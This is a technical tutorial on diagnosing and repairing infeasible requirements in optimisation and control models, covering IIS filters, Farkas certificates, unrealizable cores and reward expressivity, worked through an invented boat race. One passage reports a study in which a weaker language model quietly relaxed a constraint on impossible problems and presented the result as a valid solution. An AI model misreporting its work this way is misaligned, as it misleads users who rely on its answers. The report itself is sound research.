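Suppose the organisers of the undiscounted boat race impose four requirements on the average run. A lap of the lagoon burns one unit of fuel and the detour burns none. The leg to the finish burns three units, whether the boat sets off from the start or from the lagoon.

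| Requirement | In the program |
|---|---|
| laps: at least 4 | $x_{\text{circle}} \ge 4$ |
| score: at least 15 | $10\,x_{\text{race}} + x_{\text{circle}} + 10\,x_{\text{leave}} \ge 15$ |
| fuel: at most 5 | $3\,x_{\text{race}} + x_{\text{circle}} + 3\,x_{\text{leave}} \le 5$ |
| steps: at most 20 | $x_{\text{race}} + x_{\text{detour}} + x_{\text{circle}} + x_{\text{leave}} \le 20$ |

As before, the balance equations make every boat finish exactly once, which earns 10 points and burns 3 of the 5 units of fuel. Each lap burns one unit, so the fuel limit allows at most 2 laps. It therefore conflicts with both the laps requirement, which needs at least 4 laps, and the score requirement, which needs at least 5 after counting the points for finishing. The step limit allows 18 laps, so it conflicts with neither requirement.

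Each IIS also contains both balance equations, since without either of them the boat would not have to finish. But those equations describe how the race works and the organisers cannot change them, so the searches below keep them in place and test only the four requirements. *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements*, a support article from the solver company Gurobi, recommends this when a large part of the model is fixed. The drawback is that some of the fixed parts may be irrelevant to the conflict.

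At $\gamma = 1$, the program admits some counts that no policy can produce. A verdict of infeasibility is still valid, because if even this larger set of counts contains no solution, no policy can meet the requirements. After a repair, however, the designer should check that some policy for the boat can produce the counts in the solution.

### Reading the multipliers

A Farkas certificate proves each conflict. Write the start's equation as $x_{\text{race}} + x_{\text{detour}} = 1$ and the lagoon's as $x_{\text{leave}} - x_{\text{detour}} = 0$. Multiplying the constraints by the numbers in a row of the table and adding them up cancels every variable. (The step limit always has multiplier zero.)

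| Certificate | Laps | Score | Fuel | Start | Lagoon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laps against fuel | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 3 | $0 \ge 2$ |
| score against fuel | 0 | 1 | −1 | −7 | −7 | $0 \ge 3$ |
| average of the two | ½ | ½ | −1 | −2 | −2 | $0 \ge 2.5$ |

The number on the right is the amount by which the fuel limit falls short. Raising the limit to 7 removes the contradiction between laps and fuel, but the one between score and fuel remains until the limit reaches 8. At 8, a boat that detours, circles five times and leaves meets all four requirements. It scores exactly 15 and takes seven steps.

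The last row is also a valid certificate, and a solver could return something like it. It involves three requirements, but no conflict needs all three, so the requirements with nonzero multipliers in a certificate do not necessarily form an IIS. Gleeson and Ryan proved in 1990 which certificates do give an IIS, as Pfetsch recounts in *xternal_miniisc.c*, a documentation file for the open-source solver SCIP. If the constraints are inequalities, the certificates whose contradiction is at least as strong as $0 \ge 1$ form a polyhedron whose corners correspond one to one with the IISs. The averaged certificate, once rescaled, lies on the edge between two corners.

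### Four filters

The tutorial *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) describes several procedures for reducing an infeasible model to an IIS. Most need only a solver that can decide whether a set of constraints is feasible.

The deletion filter drops each constraint in turn. If the rest become feasible, the constraint was necessary and goes back in. If they remain infeasible, it stays out for good. With the boat's requirements in the order laps, score, fuel, steps, the filter runs as follows:

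- Without laps, the rest are still infeasible, so laps stays out.
- Without score, only fuel and steps remain, which is feasible, so score goes back.
- Without fuel, score and steps are feasible, so fuel goes back.
- Without steps, score and fuel are still infeasible, so steps stays out.

The result is {score, fuel}. If score comes before laps in the list, the filter drops score first and returns {laps, fuel}. In general, according to Chinneck, the filter returns the IIS whose first member comes latest in the list. Someone who trusts certain requirements can test them first, so that the filter discards them where it can and leaves the doubtful ones.

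The filter solves one problem per constraint. For linear programs, this usually takes only a small fraction of the time the solver needed to detect the infeasibility, because each problem differs so little from the last that the solver can start from its previous answer. Models with whole-number variables lose this advantage, and the filter can be very slow on them.

The additive method starts with no constraints and adds them in order until the set becomes infeasible. The last one added must belong to a conflict, so the method keeps it, removes the others and starts adding again. It stops when the constraints it has kept are infeasible by themselves. In the boat race, laps is feasible alone and with score. Adding fuel makes the set infeasible, so the method keeps fuel. Fuel alone is feasible, but fuel with laps is not, which gives the conflict {laps, fuel} after five tests. The deletion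 filter found the other conflict from the same list.

The additive method needs few tests when a small conflict appears early in a long list. If the first two of a thousand requirements conflict, it needs only three tests, while the deletion filter needs a thousand. If the order is unfavorable, the additive method can go through most of the list again for each member of the IIS. A hybrid method adds constraints until the set becomes infeasible, then runs the deletion filter on that set.

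The elastic filter adds a non-negative variable $e$ to each requirement, which allows the requirement to be violated. For example, "laps at least 4" becomes $x_{\text{circle}} + e_{\text{laps}} \ge 4$. The filter minimises the sum of these variables, then removes $e$ from every requirement where it is positive in the solution, so that those requirements can no longer be violated. It repeats these two steps until the requirements without an $e$ are infeasible together.

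For the boat, two solutions tie for the smallest total stretch, which is 3. With five laps, only fuel stretches, by 3. With four, fuel stretches by 2 and score by 1. If the solver returns four laps, fuel and score become rigid, the next solve is infeasible, and the filter has found an IIS in two solves. If it returns five, only fuel becomes rigid. Laps and score both stretch in the next solve, and the filter stops after the third with {laps, score, fuel}. This set contains both conflicts but is not irreducible, so a deletion filter must then reduce it to an IIS.

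The elastic filter tends to find small conflicts. In each round, at least one member of every IIS stretches, so the number of rounds before the final infeasible one is at most the size of the smallest IIS.

The sensitivity filter needs no further solves. Many solvers begin by minimising the total violation of the constraints. A minimum above zero proves infeasibility, and the same solve gives a multiplier for every constraint. The filter discards each constraint whose multiplier is zero. In the boat race the minimum violation is 3, and loosening the laps requirement slightly would not reduce it, because the score requirement forces more laps anyway. The filter therefore discards laps along with steps and leaves {score, fuel}.

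The sensitivity filter discards laps even though laps belongs to a conflict. Chinneck notes that the filter can miss constraints that are part of some IIS, and that it tends to lead to larger IISs. Because it is fast, it works well with the deletion filter, which can apply it after each permanent deletion to remove many constraints at once.

| Filter | Solves needed | Boat race result | Main weakness |
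|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | one per constraint | {score, fuel} after 4 | slow with whole-number variables |
| Additive | few if the conflict is small and early | {laps, fuel} after 5 | repeats much of the list otherwise |
| Elastic | at most the size of the smallest IIS, plus one | {score, fuel} after 2, or all three after 3 | may return more than one conflict |
| Sensitivity | none after infeasibility is detected | {score, fuel} | can discard members of other conflicts |

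An IIS is only useful if somebody can understand it, and the IIS of a large occupancy program could contain a long chain of balance equations. Chinneck gives a network model example whose IIS has 22 balance equations and five bounds on variables. Adding the equations reduces them to one equation in five variables, just as adding the boat's two equations gave the rule that every boat finishes once.

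The filters can also help diagnose unbounded programs. An unbounded program has an infeasible dual, so an IIS of the dual identifies a minimal set of variables that can grow without limit. In the undiscounted race, before the organisers add their requirements, the dual inequality for circling is an IIS by itself, and it identifies the same action as the ray. When a designer has several objectives, Chinneck suggests requiring all of them to reach their best achievable values at once. If the objectives compete, the program is infeasible, and its IISs show which ones cannot do so together.

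### Repairing every conflict

Chinneck's basic procedure is to isolate an IIS, repair it, and look for another if the model is still infeasible. Organisers who first see {laps, fuel} might raise the fuel limit to 7, find that {score, fuel} still makes the program infeasible, and raise the limit to 8. Or they might reduce the laps to 2 and then, when {score, fuel} appears, reduce the score to 12. The second approach weakens two requirements when raising the fuel limit to 8 would have been enough. The organisers couldn't have known this from the first IIS, because it doesn't show that the fuel limit also conflicts with the score.

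Listing every IIS before deciding is often impractical because there can be so many. Suppose a season has 20 races, and two officials have each written a rule requiring at least one lap in every race. After setting aside enough fuel to finish, the boats have enough for only 19.5 laps across the season. Each IIS then consists of the fuel limit and one official's copy of the rule for each race. These 41 requirements have $2^{20}$ IISs, more than a million, but adding enough fuel for half a lap resolves them all.

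The smallest repair, in the sense of removing as few constraints as possible, must remove at least one member of every IIS. Computer scientists call such a set a hitting set. Let $y_i$ be 1 if we remove constraint $i$ and 0 if we keep it. The problem is then

$$\min \sum_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in I} y_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every IIS } I.$$

The constraints that remain form a maximum feasible subset, meaning that no larger set of the constraints can hold together. In the boat race that subset is {laps, score, steps}, and the smallest repair is to remove fuel. The pair {fuel, steps} is also feasible, and adding either laps or score would make it infeasible, but it keeps only two of the four requirements.

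Pfetsch describes a method, published by Parker and Ryan in 1996, that solves the problem without listing every IIS. The solver starts with a few IISs, finds the smallest set of constraints that includes at least one from each, and removes that set from the model. If the remaining constraints are still infeasible, the solver finds an IIS among them, adds it to the list and repeats the process. In the boat race, if the list contains only {laps, fuel}, the solver might remove laps. The remaining constraints still include the IIS {score, fuel}, so the solver adds it to the list. Fuel is the only requirement in both IISs, so the solver then removes fuel instead of laps.

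Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. A quick approximation is to remove every constraint that an elastic solution violates. This always restores feasibility, because the elastic solution satisfies all the other constraints, but it can remove far more than necessary. In one test model that Chinneck reports, the elastic solution violated 211 constraints when removing one would have been enough. Chinneck's heuristic removes whichever constraint reduces the total violation most, and repeats until the model is feasible. For the boat, it would remove the fuel constraint, which reduces the total from 3 to zero, rather than the score constraint, which reduces it only to 2.

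Designers rarely want to delete a requirement altogether, though. An elastic relaxation can show how far each one has to give way, if somebody sets a price per unit of violation. In the boat race the answer depends on how the price of fuel compares with the others:

- If a unit of fuel costs less than a point, the fuel limit rises to 8 and nothing else changes.
- If it costs more than a point but less than a point and a lap together, the fuel limit rises to 7 and the score requirement drops to 14.
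- If it costs more than a point and a lap together, the fuel limit stays at 5, the laps requirement drops to 2 and the score requirement to 12.

Setting all penalty weights to 1 treats a lap, a point and a unit of fuel as equally important. A relaxation can therefore introduce wrong weights into a problem that began as a conflict between requirements.

One could change a coefficient instead of a limit. If a lap burned 0.4 units of fuel, five laps and the leg to the finish would burn exactly 5 units, and all the original limits could stay. That would be the right repair if someone had mismeasured the fuel use of a lap.

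### How small a conflict can be

An irreducible conflict may be larger than the smallest possible one. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) studies how large this gap is for a given conflict in programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Finding the smallest conflict is NP-hard even for linear programs, but one can prove lower bounds on its size by looking at behaviours that fail.

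In the boat race, a boat that goes straight to the finish violates only laps and score, so any infeasible set of requirements must contain at least one of these two. Otherwise the straight race would satisfy the whole set. A boat that circles five times and then finishes violates only fuel, so every infeasible set must also contain fuel. Every conflict therefore has at least two requirements, and both of the conflicts found above are as small as possible. Bounding the size of a conflict is another hitting-set problem, because for each behaviour, a conflict must contain at least one requirement that the behaviour violates, just as a repair must include at least one requirement from each conflict.

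Fischetti's algorithm collects such points until the lower bound equals the size of a known conflict or time runs out. In tests on 30 competition problems with the commercial solver Gurobi, the bound and the size matched in every run for 15 problems. On 5 of those 15, Gurobi's ordinary IIS finder followed by a deletion filter had already found a conflict of the same size. On nine of the other ten, this simpler method came within 25 percent of that size, and on the tenth it found a conflict of 52 elements where 30 were enough. Some gaps were much larger on the harder problems. On one, the simpler method found a conflict of 253 elements, while Fischetti's search typically found one of 67. Fischetti's search did worse on another problem, typically ending with 241 elements when the simpler method found 211.

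For everyday diagnosis, the IIS a solver returns is probably good enough. Fischetti cites earlier experiments on scheduling and auction problems in which the smallest IIS had more than two fewer constraints than the solver's in only 7 percent of cases. Finding the smallest IIS took about 10,000 times as long.

Rounding can also affect what counts as a conflict. One of the competition problems contains the coefficient 0.9, which computers cannot store exactly in binary. If the rounded value is treated as exact, four elements of the problem contradict each other, but with the small errors that solvers normally tolerate, the smallest conflict has 23 elements. In another problem, two solvers accepted a set of 118 elements as a conflict even though it has an exact solution, in which some values are around $10^{24}$.

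### What solvers offer

Infeasibility analysis has been common in commercial software for decades. In a 2003 survey that Chinneck cites, 27 of 44 solvers and modelling systems included it. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis*, part of the solver's manual, describes both an IIS finder and an automatic relaxation, and warns that finding an IIS can take a lot of computation for mixed-integer models.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes the IIS finder added to the open-source solver SCIP in version 10. The finder uses the additive and deletion methods, and users can add their own. It does not guarantee an IIS of minimum size. One option deletes only constraints and keeps the variable bounds, which for an occupancy program would preserve the rule that counts cannot be negative. Another returns an infeasible set that may not be irreducible, possibly in less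 time. The release also has an exact mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs without rounding errors and can log a proof for an independent program to check.

SCIP's documentation describes a separate command that converts an infeasible model into the problem of violating as few constraints as possible. Solving that problem shows which constraints to relax, whereas the IIS command identifies one conflict. A designer with infeasible requirements would probably want to run both.

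### Which requirement is mistaken

As in McCarl and Spreen's factory example, an IIS identifies a conflict but cannot show which of the conflicting constraints is wrong. The organisers may have asked for too many laps, bought too small a tank, or overestimated the fuel a lap burns. Each mistake produces the same IIS and multipliers.

The number of conflicts a requirement takes part in is not evidence that it is mistaken. The fuel limit appears in both conflicts, and removing it is the smallest repair. But if the tank physically holds five units, the fuel limit is the one requirement that is certainly right, and the organisers must reduce both laps and score. If the limit of 5 were on expected collisions instead of fuel, the smallest repair would be to permit more collisions. A designer can mark such limits as fixed before searching for a repair, but must choose them using information that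 is not in the program.

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about supply chains, where the wrong repair can restore feasibility but let a warehouse order ten times what it can physically handle.

The researchers planted errors in working optimization models to test whether language models could find and repair them. The language models had up to 20 steps in which to request an IIS, change constraints and solve again. On 284 test problems, 22 general-purpose models restored feasibility 27.6 percent of the time on average, while two small models trained specifically for the task reached 97.2 percent. The general-purpose models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so their scores probably understate what is possible now.

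About a quarter of the general-purpose models' feasible repairs still failed checks based on inventory theory, such as whether orders fluctuated too much. The best of these models did well when the IIS directly identified the error, but they solved between 0 and 7 percent of the cases where inflated demand or a wrong time period made the IIS misleading.

A language model can also remove a conflict by deleting a correct requirement. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had two language models translate puzzles and scheduling problems into a formal language for a solver. When the solver found no solution, the model received either a plain error message or a minimal unsatisfiable core, the logician's name for an IIS. It was also told to correct any constraint that misstated the problem, but to change nothing if the problem really had no solution.

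Of the 14 problems that were truly infeasible, the weaker model invented solutions to 11 when given plain error messages and to 1 when given the core. One task was to colour four mutually adjacent regions with three colours. Given only the error message, the model relaxed the rule against neighbours sharing a colour and presented the result as a solution. The stronger model invented no solutions with either kind of feedback, so the benefit may be limited to weaker models.

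Language models can also explain a conflict to people who don't read equations. In Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues' *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a user asks why a plan recommends one option over another. The method turns the user's alternative into a constraint, requires a better result than the current plan's, and computes an IIS of the resulting infeasible problem. A language model then writes an explanation from a graph of the constraints in the IIS. The explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those written without the graph. Models given only the question can wrongly describe a feasible alternative as impossible.

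*Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of repair to the user. The system searches for delivery routes that trade off length against the total violation of the requirements, and a language model writes a program that converts each route into a suggested change, such as a larger vehicle or a later deadline. For the boat, the suggestions might include a fuel limit of 8 with all other requirements unchanged, or the original fuel limit with two laps and 12 points.

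## Checking requirements on an agent's behaviour against a model of its world

The requirements on the boat were limits on averages, such as laps or fuel per run. Engineers who build controllers for cars, aircraft and networks often need other kinds of requirement, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9" or "restore power within 100 milliseconds, whatever fails". If they have a mathematical model of the controller's surroundings, a program can check whether any controller could meet these requirements. The methods below are published adaptations of Farkas certificates and IISs to this setting, but the boat examples are again invented.

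### Certificates for probabilities

Suppose that every action in the boat race now carries some risk of sinking.

| State | Action | Finish | Lagoon | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | race | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| start | detour | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| lagoon | circle | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| lagoon | leave | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The organisers require boats to finish with probability at least 0.95. To prove that no policy can do this, let $f(s)$ be a floor on the probability that a boat in state $s$ eventually sinks, whatever it does. The floors are valid if, for every state and action,

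$$f(s) \le P(\text{sink} \mid s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s').$$

The values $f(\text{lagoon}) = 0.1$ and $f(\text{start}) = 0.19$ satisfy all four inequalities. Therefore, under every policy, a boat sinks with probability at least 0.19 and finishes with probability at most 0.81.

This argument holds only if every policy ends with the boat either finishing or sinking. If boats could circle safely forever, a floor of 0.1 in the lagoon would still satisfy the inequalities, even though a circling boat would never sink.

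*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) derives such certificates from Farkas' lemma. A certificate can show that every policy, or that some policy, reaches a goal with probability at least, or at most, a given number. A certificate about every policy has one number per state, like the ceilings in the dual program. A certificate about some policy has one number per action in each state, and these are essentially the expected counts of an undiscounted occupancy measure. Anyone can check a certificate by substituting its numbers into the inequalities, without trusting the program that found it.

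### The part of the model that explains the result

The floors $f(\text{lagoon}) = 0$ and $f(\text{start}) = 0.1$ are also valid and, though weaker, still rule out the organisers' requirement that at most 5 percent of boats sink. Because the lagoon's floor is zero, the proof doesn't depend on what happens there. Even if every boat that reached the lagoon went on to finish, too many would sink on the way, so the organisers should look at the two routes out of the start. If they had required only 85 percent of boats to finish, the start alone would not explain the failure, and the lagoon's floor would have to be positive.

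Funke and colleagues use the term "witnessing subsystem" for a part of the model that is enough to prove a claim. It keeps some of the states and redirects every move into a dropped state to the outcome that counts against the claim, which here is finishing. If the claim holds in the subsystem, it also holds in the full model, because restoring the dropped states cannot make sinking less likely. The remaining states must keep all their actions, because otherwise one could delete the safe actions and wrongly conclude that every policy is dangerous.

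The paper's main theorem is that a set of states forms a witnessing subsystem exactly when some non-negative certificate is zero everywhere outside it. The smallest witnessing subsystem therefore comes from the non-negative certificate with the most zeros. A witnessing subsystem narrows a conflict down to a few states, rather than to a few requirements as an IIS does.

Finding the smallest witnessing subsystem is NP-complete, even for a process with no choices and no loops. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a network has a clique of $k$ vertices, meaning $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another, which is known to be hard. It turns a network with $n$ vertices into a process that moves from the start to each vertex with probability $1/n$, from a vertex to each of its edges with probability $1/n$, and from any edge to the goal with certainty. With the remaining probability,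 the process fails. Each route to the goal passes through one vertex and one of its edges, so it has probability $1/n^2$.

Suppose a subsystem must reach the goal with probability at least $k(k-1)/n^2$ and keep at most $k + k(k-1)/2$ vertices and edges in total. It then needs at least $k(k-1)$ routes. Each edge lies on only two routes, one from each end, so the subsystem must keep at least $k(k-1)/2$ edges, which leaves room for at most $k$ vertices. For $k \ge 3$, a short count shows that the subsystem can meet both requirements only if it has exactly $k$ vertices and every pair is joined. With $k = 3$, for example, it must be a triangle, whose three vertices and three edges give six routes. A fast algorithm for finding smallest subsystems would therefore also find cliques quickly.

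A reasonably small subsystem is often good enough. Funke and colleagues' heuristic first minimises the sum of the certificate's entries. It then solves the program again with each entry weighted by the inverse of its previous value, which pushes small entries towards zero. On two MDPs, the larger with 36,850 states, the heuristic always took less than five minutes, while most exact searches reached the 30-minute limit.

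### Several requirements at once

Suppose the organisers want at least 50 percent of boats to finish by the direct route and at least 40 percent through the lagoon. Either requirement can be met alone, since a boat can finish directly with probability 0.8 or through the lagoon with probability 0.81. But no policy can meet both, because the requirements add up to 0.9 and the two probabilities add up to at most 0.81 under any policy.

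Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, show that a proof of this form exists whenever such requirements conflict. The certificate has a non-negative weight for each requirement and a ceiling for each state, which together prove that no policy's weighted total of probabilities reaches the weighted total of the thresholds. The weights, both 1 in the boat race, serve the same purpose as the multipliers in the certificates for laps, score and fuel.

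The average time to solve for a certificate was below two seconds for every model tested. The explanations varied widely in size. For claims about every policy, which include claims that requirements conflict, a subsystem of about 29 of the 12,881 states was enough in a model of devices choosing network addresses. In a model of dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about sharing resources, the smallest subsystem was the entire model of 956 states, so the certificate proved the result but did not make it easier to understand.

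Some requirements concern behaviour that never ends. For example, a patrol boat might have to keep returning to the harbour forever with probability at least 0.6, and to leave it for good at some point with probability at least 0.6. The boat could do either with certainty, but no single run does both, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 and the requirements cannot both be met. If both thresholds were 0.5, the boat could meet them by tossing a fair coin at the start to decide which to do.

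*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) certifies requirements of this kind, which logicians call ω-regular. Its method adds a record of each requirement's progress to the state. It then finds the sets of states in which the agent can stay for ever, and works out which requirements the agent can satisfy together in each set. The 2024 certificates already cover the only remaining part, the probability of ending up in each set. The full certificate includes a proof for each of these steps.

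The certificate's size grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of requirements. Certifying the sets added less than 25 percent to the running time for roughly 88 percent of the models tested. Certifying the full result often took up to twice as long as computing it without a certificate, and a few cases took much longer. The program uses exact fractions, so it avoids rounding errors.

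### Tracing a conflict back to a formula

Requirements on vehicles often involve continuous quantities and particular times. Signal temporal logic is a language for stating such requirements. Its basic units are predicates such as "speed is at least 0.5", and its operators specify whether a predicate must hold throughout an interval, at some moment in it, or until something else happens.

Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use IISs to debug such formulas. Their controllers plan a short way ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. Each plan is the solution of a mixed-integer linear program, in which some constraints describe how the vehicle moves and the others come from the formula. A predicate that must hold throughout an interval becomes one constraint per time step. For one that must hold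 at some moment, variables equal to 0 or 1 select the step. If no plan exists, the method proceeds as follows:

1. The solver finds an IIS.
2. The method traces each constraint in the IIS back to the predicate and time interval it came from.
3. It applies an elastic relaxation to those predicates, but not to the vehicle's physics.
4. If there is still no plan, it finds another IIS and adds the predicates involved.
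5. It turns the violations into a suggested change to a number in the formula or to a time interval.

In one example, a car starts at rest and can accelerate by at most 1 unit, but its speed must be at least 0.5 at all times. With steps of 0.2 seconds, its speed can be at most 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at the first four steps, so even at full acceleration it falls short by about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at the first three. Changing the predicate to cover the worst shortfall lowers the required speed to just below zero, which would let the car stand still forever. Changing the interval makes the requirement start at 0.6 seconds, which is probably what the designer meant.

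The method can also suggest a third repair. The speed requirement applies only if a rival car's initial speed is at least 0.5, and in the example it is 0.55. If the designer assigns a low penalty to changing this condition, the method raises the threshold to 0.56, so the requirement no longer applies and the car satisfies it trivially. Each of the three repairs is minimal by some measure, but two of them defeat the requirement's purpose.

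In a larger case study, a car must turn left across oncoming traffic. It stops in the middle of the intersection to give way, the light turns red, and at 2.1 seconds the controller cannot find a legal plan. The solver took 2.2 seconds to generate IISs containing 56 constraints. Ghosh and colleagues did not allow changes to the traffic-light rules, so the method raised the speed limit from 1 to 2.42 and the acceleration limit from 1 to about 11.9. With these limits, the simulated car turns before the oncoming cars arrive.

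As with the boat's fuel tank, this repair doesn't help if the limits are physical. The requirements may not have conflicted when the car set off, and a controller that planned further ahead might have waited behind the line. The IIS shows why the car has no legal plan from the middle of the intersection, but not whether it should have entered.

### When the environment can always win

Ghosh and colleagues also diagnose failures that depend on events the controller cannot control. In a simplified aircraft power system, the controller must restore power to an essential circuit within 100 milliseconds after a generator fails. The system's switches take up to 80 milliseconds to open or close, and one must open before another can close. If both take the full 80 milliseconds, the circuit goes without power for 160 milliseconds.

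To find such cases, the method fixes a plan and searches for the delays that harm it most. It then looks for a plan that copes with all the delays found so far, and repeats. Here it suggested either guaranteeing that each switch works within 40 milliseconds or allowing 160 milliseconds without power.

These requirements do not contradict each other, because fast switches would let the controller meet them all. In reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs controllers from logical requirements, a set of requirements is satisfiable if some sequence of inputs and outputs meets them. It is realizable only if a controller can meet them for every sequence of inputs the environment might send, without knowing future inputs.

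*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) illustrates the difference with an arbiter, a device that decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. The arbiter must eventually grant every request but must not grant any while an outside signal has closed access. The table compares these requirements with a plain contradiction.

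| Requirements on the arbiter | When it can succeed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| always grant process 1; never grant process 1 | never | contradictory |
| eventually grant every request; grant nothing while access is closed | if access opens when needed | satisfiable but unrealizable |
| the same two, assuming that access keeps reopening | whenever the assumption holds | realizable |

An ordinary search for an IIS would find no conflict in the middle row, because the solver would choose the inputs as well as the outputs and could leave access open. Showing that the requirements are unrealizable requires a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to make every possible controller violate a requirement. For the arbiter, the environment sends one request from process 1 and keeps access closed forever. The arbiter must then either ignore the request or break the access rule.

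An unrealizable core, the counterpart of an IIS, is a set of requirements that no controller can guarantee together, though a controller could guarantee the rest if any one were removed. The arbiter has two cores, each consisting of the access rule and the guarantee to one of the two processes. A designer could weaken both guarantees, so that a request can wait while access is closed, or add the assumption that access keeps reopening. The assumption is harmless if it is true, but if access closes for good, the arbiter no longer has to meet its guarantees.

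Testing a controller on recorded inputs may not reveal this kind of failure. Suppose a system must correctly predict the environment's next signal at least once. For any finite list of signal sequences, a system can be built to wait until the signals so far match only one sequence on the list, then predict the next signal from that sequence. But an environment that receives each prediction before sending its signal can always send a different one. Kress-Gazit and Torfah use a similar example to show that no finite set of input sequences is always enough to prove that requirements are unrealizable.

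Cores can also overlap, as IISs do. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) analyses a controller for a lift with three floors. Among other things, the lift must start at the first floor, never move up unless someone has pressed a button, and keep visiting every floor forever. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave the first floor. The starting floor, the rule against moving up and the visits to the second floor therefore form a core, and the first two also form a core with the visits to the third floor.

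One of the five other cores is harder to spot. It includes the rule that the lift moves at most one floor at a time, but not the starting floor. The environment presses the first-floor button once. While answering that request, the lift may move up, but it can only reach the second floor before the request disappears. If the environment never presses a button again, the lift can never return to the third floor.

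The rule against moving up without a request is the only requirement in all six cores, so it is the only one whose removal alone would resolve the conflict. Every core also includes a requirement to visit the second or third floor, so removing both of those requirements would work too. The lift would then go up only when somebody calls it, which may be what the building's owner wanted.

Adding a requirement can never make an unrealizable set realizable, so the deletion filter works here too. But each test involves solving a game against the environment, which can take a lot of computation. Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore algorithm reduces the computation by testing the different types of requirement in a convenient order, and their Punch algorithm finds every core. Most of the specifications they examined had more than one core.

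### A correct model and complete requirements

All these methods take the model of the world as given. In the boat race, the certificate proves that no policy can get boats to the finish 95 percent of the time, provided that each leg of the detour sinks 10 percent of boats. If the true figure were 2 percent, boats taking the detour could finish with probability $0.98^2$, or about 0.96, and the requirement would be achievable. The original certificate would still pass every check, because those checks use the model's numbers. In the driving case studies, Ghosh and colleagues also approximate the cars' curved motion with a linear model each time the controller plans.

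The methods also rely on somebody having written down every requirement that matters. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give an example in which the arbiter must eventually grant every request and never grant both processes at once. An arbiter that simply alternates between the two processes, even without requests, meets both requirements. Synthesis therefore succeeds, and there is no conflict to explain with a core or certificate. Kress-Gazit and Torfah conclude that completeness has no formal definition, because it depends on what the designer intended. The designer has to notice the pointless grants in the resulting behaviour and write the missing requirement.

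## Finding conflicts in the demonstrations and preferences a reward is learned from

Developers often cannot write down a reward, so they learn one from evidence. They might collect demonstrations from people who do the task well, or ask people which of two behaviours is better. The behaviour is then known and the reward is unknown, but the algebra barely changes. If policies $A$ and $B$ have occupancy measures $x_A$ and $x_B$, the judgment that $A$ is better means

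$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big[x_A(s,a) - x_B(s,a)\big] > 0.$$

The counts are fixed, so this is a linear constraint on the rewards $r(s,a)$. If a set of such constraints is infeasible, no reward of the assumed kind fits all the evidence, and an IIS picks out judgments that conflict.

### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked whether a designer can always find a reward for a given task. In one version, the designer lists the acceptable policies, and the reward must give all of them the same return and every other deterministic policy a lower one. They proved that some tasks have no such reward if it must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

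Their simplest example has two states and two actions, which can be illustrated with a boat. Suppose a patrol boat passes a red buoy and a green buoy in turn, forever, and each time keeps the buoy on its left or its right. The harbour master wants one buoy on the left and the other on the right, but doesn't mind which is which. If we write the red buoy's side first, LR and RL are acceptable, while LL and RR are not.

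The choice of side doesn't affect where the boat goes next, so every policy passes each buoy equally often. When we compare LR with LL, the red buoy's rewards cancel and the comparison depends only on the rewards at the green buoy.

| Requirement | What the reward must do |
|---|---|
| LR beats LL | make right better than left at green |
| RL beats RR | make left better than right at green |
| LR beats RR | make left better than right at red |
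| RL beats LL | make right better than left at red |

The first two requirements contradict each other, but either could hold alone, so they form an IIS of size two. The last two form another. A Markov reward scores each pass separately, so it cannot make going left at one buoy better only when the boat goes right at the other.

An even smaller conflict can come from a single requirement. In the boat race, suppose the designer wants a boat that races straight to the finish and would leave the lagoon if it were ever there, and rejects one that also races straight to the finish but would circle in the lagoon. Neither boat enters the lagoon, so their counts are identical and the requirement reduces to $0 > 0$, which is an IIS by itself.

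Abel and colleagues use a linear program to test whether a reward exists that separates the acceptable policies from the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. The program looks for a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same return, higher than that of every fringe policy by at least $\epsilon$, and makes $\epsilon$ as large as possible. A suitable reward exists exactly when the largest $\epsilon$ is positive. In practice the rewards also need a cap, because multiplying them by a constant multiplies $\epsilon$ by the same constant, and the program would be unbounded for any task that has a suitable reward.

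Checking the fringe is enough because improving a policy's action in one state at a time eventually makes it optimal. These improvements never take an acceptable policy out of the acceptable set, since the next policy would be on the fringe, where returns are lower. An optimal policy must therefore be acceptable. Improving an unacceptable policy until it is optimal must then pass through the fringe, so the original policy is no better than some fringe policy. The test runs in polynomial time. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each has only 40 neighbours.

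Abel and colleagues ran experiments on small random environments. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Judgments collected in different environments can therefore conflict even if each set is consistent.

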